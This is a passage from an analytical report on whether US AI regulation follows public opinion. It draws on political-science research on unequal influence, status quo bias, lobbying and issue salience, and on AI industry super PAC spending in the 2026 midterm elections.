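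Gilens answers in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that having influence is different from liking the outcome. He also doubts that outcomes match middle-class preferences often enough to satisfy the middle class. For AI, the distinction matters mainly over time. Deployment could stay close to what the public wants as long as influential people happen to want the same, but the public would have no way to keep it there if those people changed their minds. Lundgren and Tallberg found that their elite group cared less about AI safety than everyone else, which suggests that the match is already imperfect.

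Enns's 2026 paper also challenges a test that Gilens used in earlier work and that other researchers have copied. Gilens had looked only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points, and found that support among the rich predicted adoption while support among the poor did not. Enns argues that the test falls victim to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Invented figures show how this can happen:

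| Type of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The rich like it more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each type, 20 more points of support among the poor is associated with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But if the four rows are equally common, combining them gives an average chance of 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the poor appear to have no influence. Something similar happened in Gilens's data. When Enns accounted for the higher adoption rate of proposals that the rich liked more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33.

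The larger coefficient does not prove that the poor have influence either. In the invented table, the chance of adoption is always five points plus half the support among the rich, so a legislature that ignored the poor could have produced every row. Enns confirmed this problem by simulating policymakers who responded only to the rich, and the corrected test still indicated that the poor had influence. Enns concludes that the income groups' opinions in these data are too similar to show which group policymakers follow.

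The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), asked Enns whether Gilens's conclusions were so wrong, since proposals become law more often when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns's paper leaves open whether this benefits the affluent, because some of the proposals were unpopular with everyone. In 1986, for instance, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A better chance of passing that cut would hardly have helped the affluent, most of whom did not support it.

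### The public against organised interests

The dispute over income groups may matter less for AI than the attention to it suggests. A family at the 90th percentile of income is not especially powerful. Enns points out that two public-school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. The people with the most to lose from AI regulation are founders, investors and companies, and Gilens's data include no survey of billionaires' views. Gilens and Page expected their figures to understate the influence of the truly wealthy. Enns thinks the very rich probably have too much influence, but that these data can't show it.

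The data do include organised interests, whose positions differ enough from the public's to tell the two apart. In Gilens and Page's study, the overall position of interest groups was almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted, with a correlation of 0.04. For business groups, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10. Interest groups also tended to oppose change. When groups took a position on a proposal, most of them opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

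Enns ran a regression with separate measures for the public as a whole (not divided by income), business groups, and mass-membership groups such as unions. All three predicted whether a policy changed. The coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for the membership groups, and the difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. These coefficients are not comparable with Gilens and Page's because they come from a different type of regression. The result supports premise 3 more than the original study did, but it doesn't prove that opinion caused the policies, since politicians and interest groups also work to shape opinion.

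Premise 3 is about what happens when organised interests object. In Gilens and Page's regression, strong opposition from interest groups cut the chance of adoption to 16% when the public and the affluent were neutral. Bashir found that the median group got its way 30% of the time when interest groups and the affluent both opposed what it wanted. Some of those wins must have come from proposals that the median group disliked and that would have failed anyway. Organised opposition seems to lower the public's chances a good deal, but it doesn't always defeat what the public wants.

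### Over time, in the states and abroad

Studies that follow opinion over time are more encouraging. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, which Benjamin Page wrote with Robert Shapiro in 1983, looked for significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy moved the same way. When policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, which is modestly better than chance. It did so more often when the shift was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Gilens and Page accept the figure but argue that the relationship may be largely or wholly spurious, because Page and Shapiro did not account for what the affluent and interest groups wanted.

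Researchers can also compare the 50 states, whose governments face the same questions with different publics. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each state, on subjects from abortion to health care. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have it, so policy was highly responsive. But it matched the majority's view only about half the time, which is no better than chance. These policies showed the combination of a steep slope and poor congruence that Matsusaka's equation allows for.

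State policy appears to follow public opinion more closely over longer periods. *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2022) uses more than eight decades of data on opinion, elections and policy in the US states. It finds that governments respond only a little in any given year, but that these responses accumulate until policy has moved a long way towards what voters want. Much of the change comes from sitting politicians adapting, as well as from voters replacing them. That fits the accountability theory of elections at least as well as the selection theory, which is encouraging for AI policy because voters do not yet know which candidates share their views on AI.

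AI policy could still lag far behind public opinion if it responds slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that policy closes 5% of the remaining gap each year. Closing half the gap would take almost 14 years, even if opinion and the technology didn't change. ChatGPT came out four years ago. Slow adjustment works well for school funding or abortion law, where the choices stay much the same for decades, but it may never catch up with a product that changes several times a year.

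The evidence on whether states and legislators favour the rich is mixed. Enns cites a study by Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington that used votes instead of opinion polls. They compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that lower income meant less representation. In Congress, Larry Bartels found senators less responsive to poorer constituents, but two other researchers repeated the analysis with much larger samples and did not find this difference.

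If American campaign finance were the main reason for unequal influence, countries with less private money in politics, such as Germany, should be more equal. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer used a design like Gilens's and found that German federal policy tended to match the opinions of the rich but had no relationship, or even a negative one, with the opinions of the poor. AcaWiki's *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies* summarises research by Bartels that reached a similar conclusion about rich democracies in general. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* compared policy and opinion across many countries and found a much smaller advantage for the rich.

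Other political economists study taxes and benefits instead of polls, and conclude that governments mostly serve the economic interests of the middle class. Some of the disagreement is probably about method, since the opinions of rich and poor may be as hard to separate in Germany as in the United States. But if the German result is right, limiting super PACs would not be enough to make American policy follow majority opinion. Politicians who come mostly from the educated middle class might favour the views of people like themselves even if they received no money from donors.

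### Status quo bias

*Status quo bias* in politics is the tendency of existing policy to survive even when most people want to change it. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted happened only about 30% of the time, and changes that 80% wanted happened about 43% of the time. Bashir found that even changes supported by at least 80% of the affluent passed only 52% of the time, compared with 47% for changes with that much support among people with median incomes. When the affluent and interest groups both strongly favoured a proposal, it still failed 44% of the time.

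American institutions produce much of this bias by design. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and usually the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. Opponents can stop a bill at any one of these veto points, so popular ideas can wait for years. One of the strongly favoured proposals that Gilens and Page recorded as failing was a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, which the Clinton administration could not get through Congress. Congress created one in 2003, under President George W. Bush.

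Status quo bias can also help the public, since a majority that wants to keep things as they are will usually succeed. Bashir argues that the bias may have favoured average citizens in these data, because they preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did when the two disagreed. With AI, the public more often wants something that requires a new law. Companies can generally release a model or put a chatbot in a toy without permission, so if Congress does nothing, deployment continues. The effect of doing nothing also grows as the technology changes. Leaving speed limits alone for ten years keeps traffic policy roughly the same, while leaving AI laws alone for that long may allow a great deal that nobody had imagined when the legislature last voted.

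On federal preemption, however, the difficulty of passing laws favours the public. Most voters opposed a ten-year block on state AI rules, and a general block of that kind needs an act of Congress, which has to get past the same veto points. Existing laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety are similarly protected, because a company that wants an exemption for its AI system has to persuade a legislature to change them.

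### What 80% support is worth

In a Program for Public Consultation survey, 79% of respondents wanted a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people. Gilens and Page found that 43% of policy changes with about that much support were adopted within four years. The simplest forecast applies that rate to this proposal, which makes it somewhat more likely to fail than to become federal policy in that time.

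The forecast for the same level of public support would change depending on what affluent people and interest groups want. Suppose 80% of the affluent also want the test. Gilens and Page's regression then gives it about a 45% chance of success if interest groups are neutral. Strong opposition from those groups lowers the chance to roughly 30%, and strong backing raises it to about 60%.

The 43% and the adjusted figures can't be applied directly to an AI bill. They describe federal proposals from 1981 to 2002, on subjects such as taxes, defence and school prayer, and Congress has changed a great deal since then. A state legislature might be much quicker. Pollsters had also thought these proposals worth asking about, so they were more prominent than most legislation. Probably few of the roughly 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 had their own national poll question.

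Support is also less firm than the 80% figure suggests. The figure measures support for an idea as a pollster described it, and the polls on California's SB 1047 showed how much the description can affect the result. A real bill on AI testing would have to specify which programs it covered, who would run the tests and what would happen to a company that failed one. Each provision would give some supporters a reason to stop backing the bill, and opponents would advertise the least popular ones.

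Gilens's team also recorded whether a policy changed, not whether a particular bill passed. If Congress considered six bills on AI testing and passed one, the proposal would count as adopted, so the chance that any single bill passes is lower than the chance that the policy is adopted. A testing requirement that Congress passed in late 2030 would still count as adopted within four years, though employers, banks and hospitals could have spent those years using the programs it was meant to keep off the market.

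## How organised interests influence policy

Gilens and Page estimate that strong opposition from interest groups lowers a popular policy's chance of adoption from about 45% to 30%. Their data can't show how the groups do this. If lobbyists and donors win over politicians who know what voters want, premise 3 fails. If politicians hear so much from lobbyists and donors that they misjudge what voters want, premise 2 fails too.

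### Why companies organise more easily than the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often do nothing about it. For example, a law that makes AI safer protects people whether or not they campaigned for it, so each person does best by leaving the work to others, and in a large group most people do. In a small group, one member may gain so much from a policy that paying for the whole campaign alone is worthwhile.

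In a simple version of the argument, someone acts only if

Δp × v > c

where v is what the outcome is worth to them, Δp is how much their effort changes its probability, and c is what the effort costs. Suppose a safety law would be worth $10 to each of 130 million American households and would cost five AI companies $200 million each. The law is worth passing, since its benefits come to $1.3 billion and its costs to $1 billion. But if a letter to a senator raises the chance of passage by one in a million, it is worth a thousandth of a cent to the household that sends it. A company that can lower the chance by ten percentage points gains $20 million on average, so it could spend $10 million on lobbyists and still come out ahead.

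The amount at stake may be much larger. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for tighter campaign-finance rules, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026. A law that reduced the value of a company that size by 0.1% would cost its owners about $1 billion.

Olson expected large groups to organise mainly when they could force people to join or offer members something that outsiders couldn't get, such as legal help from a union. That is too pessimistic, because people do campaign for things they believe in, even when they would personally be better off staying at home. A rich donor can also help a large group organise by paying its bills. Some of the money for campaigns to regulate AI comes from such donors, although they have interests of their own.

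### Three AI rules in Wilson's table

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many, and named each combination. The AI examples in this table are this report's own.

| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics (limits on where companies can build data centres) | Entrepreneurial politics (safety laws for frontier models, chatbot rules for children) |
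| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics (tax breaks for data centres) | Majoritarian politics (a national benefit for workers who lose their jobs to AI) |

A safety law for frontier models would make nearly everyone a little safer but burden a handful of developers. Wilson thought that such laws needed a politician or campaigner who could mobilise the many people they would help, often after a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. Without someone like Nader, the developers can lobby the few legislators who will decide whether a bill passes, while most of the people it would protect have never heard of it.

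Chatbot rules for children are a borderline case of the same category. Parents whose child has been harmed have a lot at stake, and advocacy groups such as Common Sense Media already campaign on behalf of families. Companies may also oppose these rules less strongly, since children probably account for little of their revenue.

With data centres, both sides have reason to organise. The neighbours would have to live with the building, and they are few enough to meet in one town hall. The developer and the landowner have just as much at stake. Wilson's table therefore suggests that the public will have the most control over where data centres go and the least over frontier models. Nearly all the local ballot measures of November 2026 went against data centres, which fits the data centre part of that prediction.

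A rule can also move from one box to another. Opponents often describe a cost to a few companies as a cost to everyone, as the California Chamber of Commerce did when it warned in a poll that SB 1047 would hurt small startups. Companies also want different things from regulation. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quotes the former diplomat James Lewis, who argues that regulation can benefit a company by hindering its competitors. If Lewis is right, some AI companies would gain a lot from a safety law, which would put the law in the interest-group box. It would then have a better chance of passing, but its rich supporters would also have more say over its contents.

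### Lobbying

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues found in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that the side with more money won only about half the time. They took a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government, interviewed people on each side, and followed the issues for four years. Defenders of existing policy did better, since policy did not change on about 60% of the issues.

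One reason is that lobbying coalitions often mix rich and poor groups. A rich company often has rich opponents and poor allies, so the two sides' resources are more even than those of two groups picked at random. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing policy already reflects earlier victories. Suppose an industry defeats a bill to tighten a law it likes, then fails to pass another bill that would loosen the law further. The industry still has the law it likes, but someone counting wins would see one win and one loss and conclude that its money made no difference.

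AI companies that want light regulation didn't need an earlier victory, because few laws stood in their way. They only have to stop new ones. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lobbying may have had nothing to do with it, but the companies got this result without having to persuade a majority of legislators or voters.

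Major AI companies are spending more on lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds up the quarterly reports that companies file with the government. By its count, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

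The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first three months of the year.

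Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic alone. This is hard to reconcile with the Project On Government Oversight's percentages, which imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter. Perhaps one count includes fees to outside lobbying firms that the other leaves out.

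The totals also combine companies that are lobbying against each other. Anthropic, one of the three companies in the Project On Government Oversight's count, is pushing Congress for new safety rules. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and told the Project that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". As in the coalitions Baumgartner and colleagues studied, both sides have money, though not necessarily equal amounts.

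### Access to politicians

Lobbyists need to meet policymakers before they can persuade them. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman measured how much donations help lobbyists get those meetings. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It described the members as donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and only as local constituents to the other 127.

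The member of Congress took part in a meeting in 12.5% of the cases in which the office knew about the donations (eight meetings), and in 2.4% of the others (three meetings). Adding meetings with a chief of staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. Because chance decided which offices knew, differences between the offices are unlikely to explain the gap. With so few meetings, however, the true ratio for members could be a good deal lower or higher than five to one.

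The experiment measured who got a meeting, and a meeting may not change a vote. But a legislator who hears one side's case in person and the other's in a form letter will probably understand the first better. The donors in the experiment were ordinary members of an advocacy group. Someone who has given $25 million to a super PAC can presumably meet any legislator they like. The super PAC is not allowed to coordinate its spending with a candidate, but its donors can still ask for a meeting about a bill.

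### Misread opinion

Politicians who spend their time with an unrepresentative group may misjudge what their voters want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014. They asked what share of constituents held various views on nine issues, such as gun control and abortion, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans did so by more. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is partly because Republican citizens were more likely to contact their legislators.

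*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) found similar errors among the people who advise members of Congress. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked 101 senior staff to estimate support in their state or district for policies such as background checks on gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Most staff gave estimates that were far off. Those who reported more contact with business groups, relative to mass-membership groups, made larger errors. Staff also underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide more in offices that had received more money from fossil-fuel companies and less from environmental groups.

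These comparisons don't establish that lobbyists caused the mistakes. An aide who dislikes regulation may assume that voters agree and may also prefer to meet with business groups. But either explanation counts against premise 2.

Neither study covered AI. Politicians may judge public opinion more accurately on AI than on most subjects, because the national polls are one-sided and widely reported. They probably know less about what their own voters think of a particular bill. A state senator considering a rule on chatbots for children is unlikely to have a poll of the district, and may hear mostly from companies that sell chatbots. Interested parties may have paid for any polls the senator does find, as they did with SB 1047.

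### Two networks of super PACs

Besides lobbying politicians, organised interests can try to influence who gets elected. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future for this purpose. Sataua reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) that its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network favours light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission.

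A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. It too has an arm for each party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. By Earle's count, Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the same network. Sledge adds that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. Such a condition may achieve little, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Earle reports that Public First Action passed $3 million to a PAC supporting one candidate.

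Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. In 2024 Fairshake built up a huge reserve, spent tens of millions of dollars against a few critics of crypto, and gave smaller amounts to friendly candidates in both parties. After those few expensive races, other legislators thinking about sponsoring a bill had to consider who might spend $10 million against them at the next election.

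### The primary in New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was almost certain to take the seat.

Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Earle puts spending by groups tied to Anthropic at only $10 million, which is still more than Leading the Future spent. The race drew over $40 million of outside money in all and was the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

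On 23 June 2026, Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

### The retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then far less on the general election. Sledge analysed federal records and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to competitive general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million after spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

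Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and unwanted AI systems. If so, the donors pulled back because they feared that campaigning openly for AI would hurt the candidates they wanted to help. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the donors may also have favoured safe seats because a safe incumbent will probably be voting on AI for years and will remember who helped.

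The networks did spend some money on close races, with mixed results. The table below combines figures from Sataua and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Network | What it spent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a super PAC in favour of data centres | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Sam Forstag (D) |
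| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
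| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

The networks' most expensive loss in November was in South Carolina, although White puts the AI money spent there at nearly $4.1 million rather than $4.8 million. Andrews used the spending to attack her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

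### How much money there was

Accounts of technology money in the 2026 elections give totals from about $50 million to $400 million, mostly because they count different things. Many use the work of Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries and often combines the two. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives a combined total of $250 million. Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026) covers only Musk's spending. He owns an AI company, but this money paid for a general Republican campaign.

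| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two AI networks on primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |
| $170 million | Spending by crypto super PACs | White |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to AI political groups, spent or not | Campaign Legal Center |
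| $400 million | Elon Musk's spending | Political Wire |

The figures for AI and crypto add up to $249 million, which matches White's total. AI donors gave $180 million, while super PACs spent $79 million on federal races. Most of the difference can be explained. Leading the Future had more than $20 million left over, and Anthropic's $40 million went to a nonprofit that also does other work. Some of the rest went to state elections, which the $79 million doesn't include. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes that spending.

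Some spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting from The Intercept that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Counting AI and crypto together makes the AI industry look bolder and less successful than it was. White found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on those losses. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. By White's list, AI groups spent only about $7 million on the nine losses, and three of those races involved crypto money alone. Some of the AI money came from Public First, whose losses were hardly defeats for opponents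 of regulation.

### Whether the money failed

The 2026 midterm results are only weak evidence for the view, common among commentators, that voters beat the AI industry. The strongest version is the headline of an opinion piece in In These Times, *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, more cautiously describes super PACs that struggled to turn their spending into victories. If these accounts are right, premise 3 is safer than the research on interest groups suggests.

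In New York, Bores lost even though the AI network backing him, which favoured regulation, spent more than the industry's network. The race is therefore a poor example of voters defeating the industry's money, and it doesn't prove that Leading the Future bought the result either. The primary was crowded, and the AI networks supplied only a little over half of the outside money, so Bores may not have had the most money behind him overall. Endorsements also mattered that night. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported candidates in three other House primaries, and all three won, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026). He stayed out of this one, according to Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026).

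Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and he lost his race for Congress, though the spending may not have caused his defeat. Lasher also ran on AI safety, so the district's representative may vote on AI bills much as Bores would have. Other legislators could conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law attracts $8 million of attack advertisements, or that it attracts $15 million of support. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores thought that all the spending had made AI a more prominent issue, which Leading the Future presumably did not want.

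The November results are even weaker evidence about AI, because there was a huge national swing to the Democrats. They gained at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 of the 435 House seats, as Friedman reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026). Democrats won six of the seven general-election races in the table above, whichever AI network was involved. Leading the Future backed three Republicans who lost and a Democrat who won. In Florida, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the one that wanted light regulation won. A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the source of the AI money does.

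Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of influence, because a group can win by backing favourites. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing each candidate's vote with the vote they would have received without it. Graham lost South Carolina by 4.4 points. Without the AI money, she might have lost by six, or she might have won because nobody could have called her "Data Center Darline".

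Money spent on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may help the donor after the election. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that members of Congress make time for donors. If AI donors were buying goodwill, the results can't be judged until the new Congress starts to vote, and judging them will be hard even then.

### Bills that nobody proposes

Money may have its greatest effect by keeping bills from being written. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful people often win by keeping an issue off the agenda, which leaves no conflict to study. Gilens and Page's 1,779 proposals all had a poll question, and lobbyists were active on all 98 of Baumgartner's issues, so neither study could count a bill that a legislator decided not to write.

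Matthew Crenson looked for such cases in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several large employers, adopted controls on air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had done little open lobbying, but people in Gary expected it to object, and that expectation was enough to limit discussion of the issue for years. The towns may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it illustrates how a company could get its way without spending anything that would appear in a disclosure report.

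Leading the Future's remaining $20 million could influence legislators who fear how it might be spent. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened it. The AI network's loss in South Carolina presumably made it less frightening too. So far, fear has not stopped members of Congress from proposing AI laws. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. But introducing a bill carries little political risk, because few donors will object to one that has no chance of passing. The threat of spending would matter more to a committee chair deciding which of the 99 should get a vote.

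## Why some AI issues reach voters and others do not

Supporters of an AI bill can reward or punish a committee chair only if they notice what the chair did with it. They are more likely to notice when the issue is salient, and they can act more easily when they can vote on the issue separately from others. In 2026, data centres met both conditions in dozens of American towns, while rules for frontier models mostly met neither.

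### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules help decide who controls some of the largest companies in each country, but few voters follow them. Parties and legislatures mostly avoided the subject, leaving organised managers to make the rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their skill at lobbying and legislators' deference to them, rather than to campaign donations. Executive pay drew more public attention because voters care what bosses earn, and managers had less control over that issue.

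*Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes the general rule from the book: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". This is because legislators can side with a company on an obscure rule without losing votes, and they may believe that the company understands the subject best. On a salient issue, an opponent can attack them for it in an advertisement.

Companies can also influence governments without lobbying, because governments worry about where companies will invest. The Blavatnik School of Government's page *Pepper Culpepper* calls this *structural power* and reports Culpepper's view that high salience can counterbalance it. A town council that approves a data centre in the hope of tax revenue is responding to structural power. The people of Gary, Indiana, were also responding to it if they kept quiet about air pollution because they expected U.S. Steel to object.

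The public may notice some parts of an AI law and not others. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents. The requirement makes the news and is popular, so opposing it is risky. But officials also have to decide whether a near miss counts as serious, how many days a developer has to report, and whether the public may read the report. These details determine most of what the law does, and officials may settle them in a hearing that only lobbyists attend.

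Culpepper's main evidence covers four countries and one policy area, and politics has become noisier since. In a later article, Culpepper nevertheless finds that quiet politics "seems alive and well", though populist movements now challenge business in new ways.

### When AI companies disagree

Business tends to have less political power when it is united, according to the political scientist Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000). The book examines well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber speaks for companies of all kinds, and American Affairs' summary of the study says it tended to lose unless it had public opinion on its side. Issues that unite business, such as the minimum wage or corporate taxes, are often ones that voters also care about, so politicians have an electoral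 reason to resist business demands.

The AI industry is close to united on data centres, because every large developer needs them. *US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even Anthropic, which funds campaigns for stricter AI rules, is to be the main user of a planned 6,400-megawatt site in Texas. Under Smith's pattern, an issue that unites the industry should be salient and public opinion should have a lot of influence on it, which is roughly what happened.

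The companies and their executives fund opposite sides on rules for frontier models, but that doesn't guarantee that the public wins. Issues that divide business are often too technical to interest voters, and then the result depends on which companies lobby better. The public may gain a rich ally, but this is another case of coincidental representation, and the ally will back only rules it can accept. A company that sells frontier models is unlikely to campaign for the temporary ban that most people in AIPI's June poll preferred to having no rules.

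A fight between companies can still draw public attention to an issue. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the losing side in a private conflict has a reason to involve the public, which may change the result. Alex Bores thought the AI money spent in New York's 12th District drew attention to AI. If so, the industry's split could help the public more through that attention than by evening out political spending.

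### Why a popular rule can lose an election

Salience matters so much because voters must accept or reject all of a candidate's positions together, which is called *issue bundling*. In *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate use bundling to explain why a democracy with competitive elections might still need ballot measures. Candidates compete mainly on the issues that decide most votes. On other issues, the winner's policy can be far from what the majority wants, and competition does little to correct it. A ballot measure lets voters decide one issue separately from their choice of candidate.

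Suppose that 1,000 people vote for a state legislator, and 700 of them favour a rule requiring AI developers to have their models tested. One candidate, Adams, supports the rule, and the other, Baker, opposes it. Only 50 people vote on the basis of the rule, and they split in the same proportion as the whole electorate, with 35 for Adams and 15 for Baker. The other 950 vote on the cost of living, and 54% of them prefer Baker, so Baker wins by 528 votes to 472.

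| | Adams (for the rule) | Baker (against it) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on the AI rule | 35 | 15 |
| Voting on the cost of living | 437 | 513 |
| Total | 472 | 528 |

Baker wins. If the rule is also on the ballot as a separate question, the same voters pass it by 700 to 300.

Baker has little reason to change position. If both candidates supported the rule, the 50 AI voters would presumably also vote based on the cost of living, and Baker would get 27 of their votes instead of 15. Baker therefore loses 12 votes in 1,000 by opposing a rule that 70% of voters want. A donor who dislikes the rule could easily pay for enough advertising to make up for the lost votes.

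More generally, Adams wins if

s > (0.5 − p) / (f − p)

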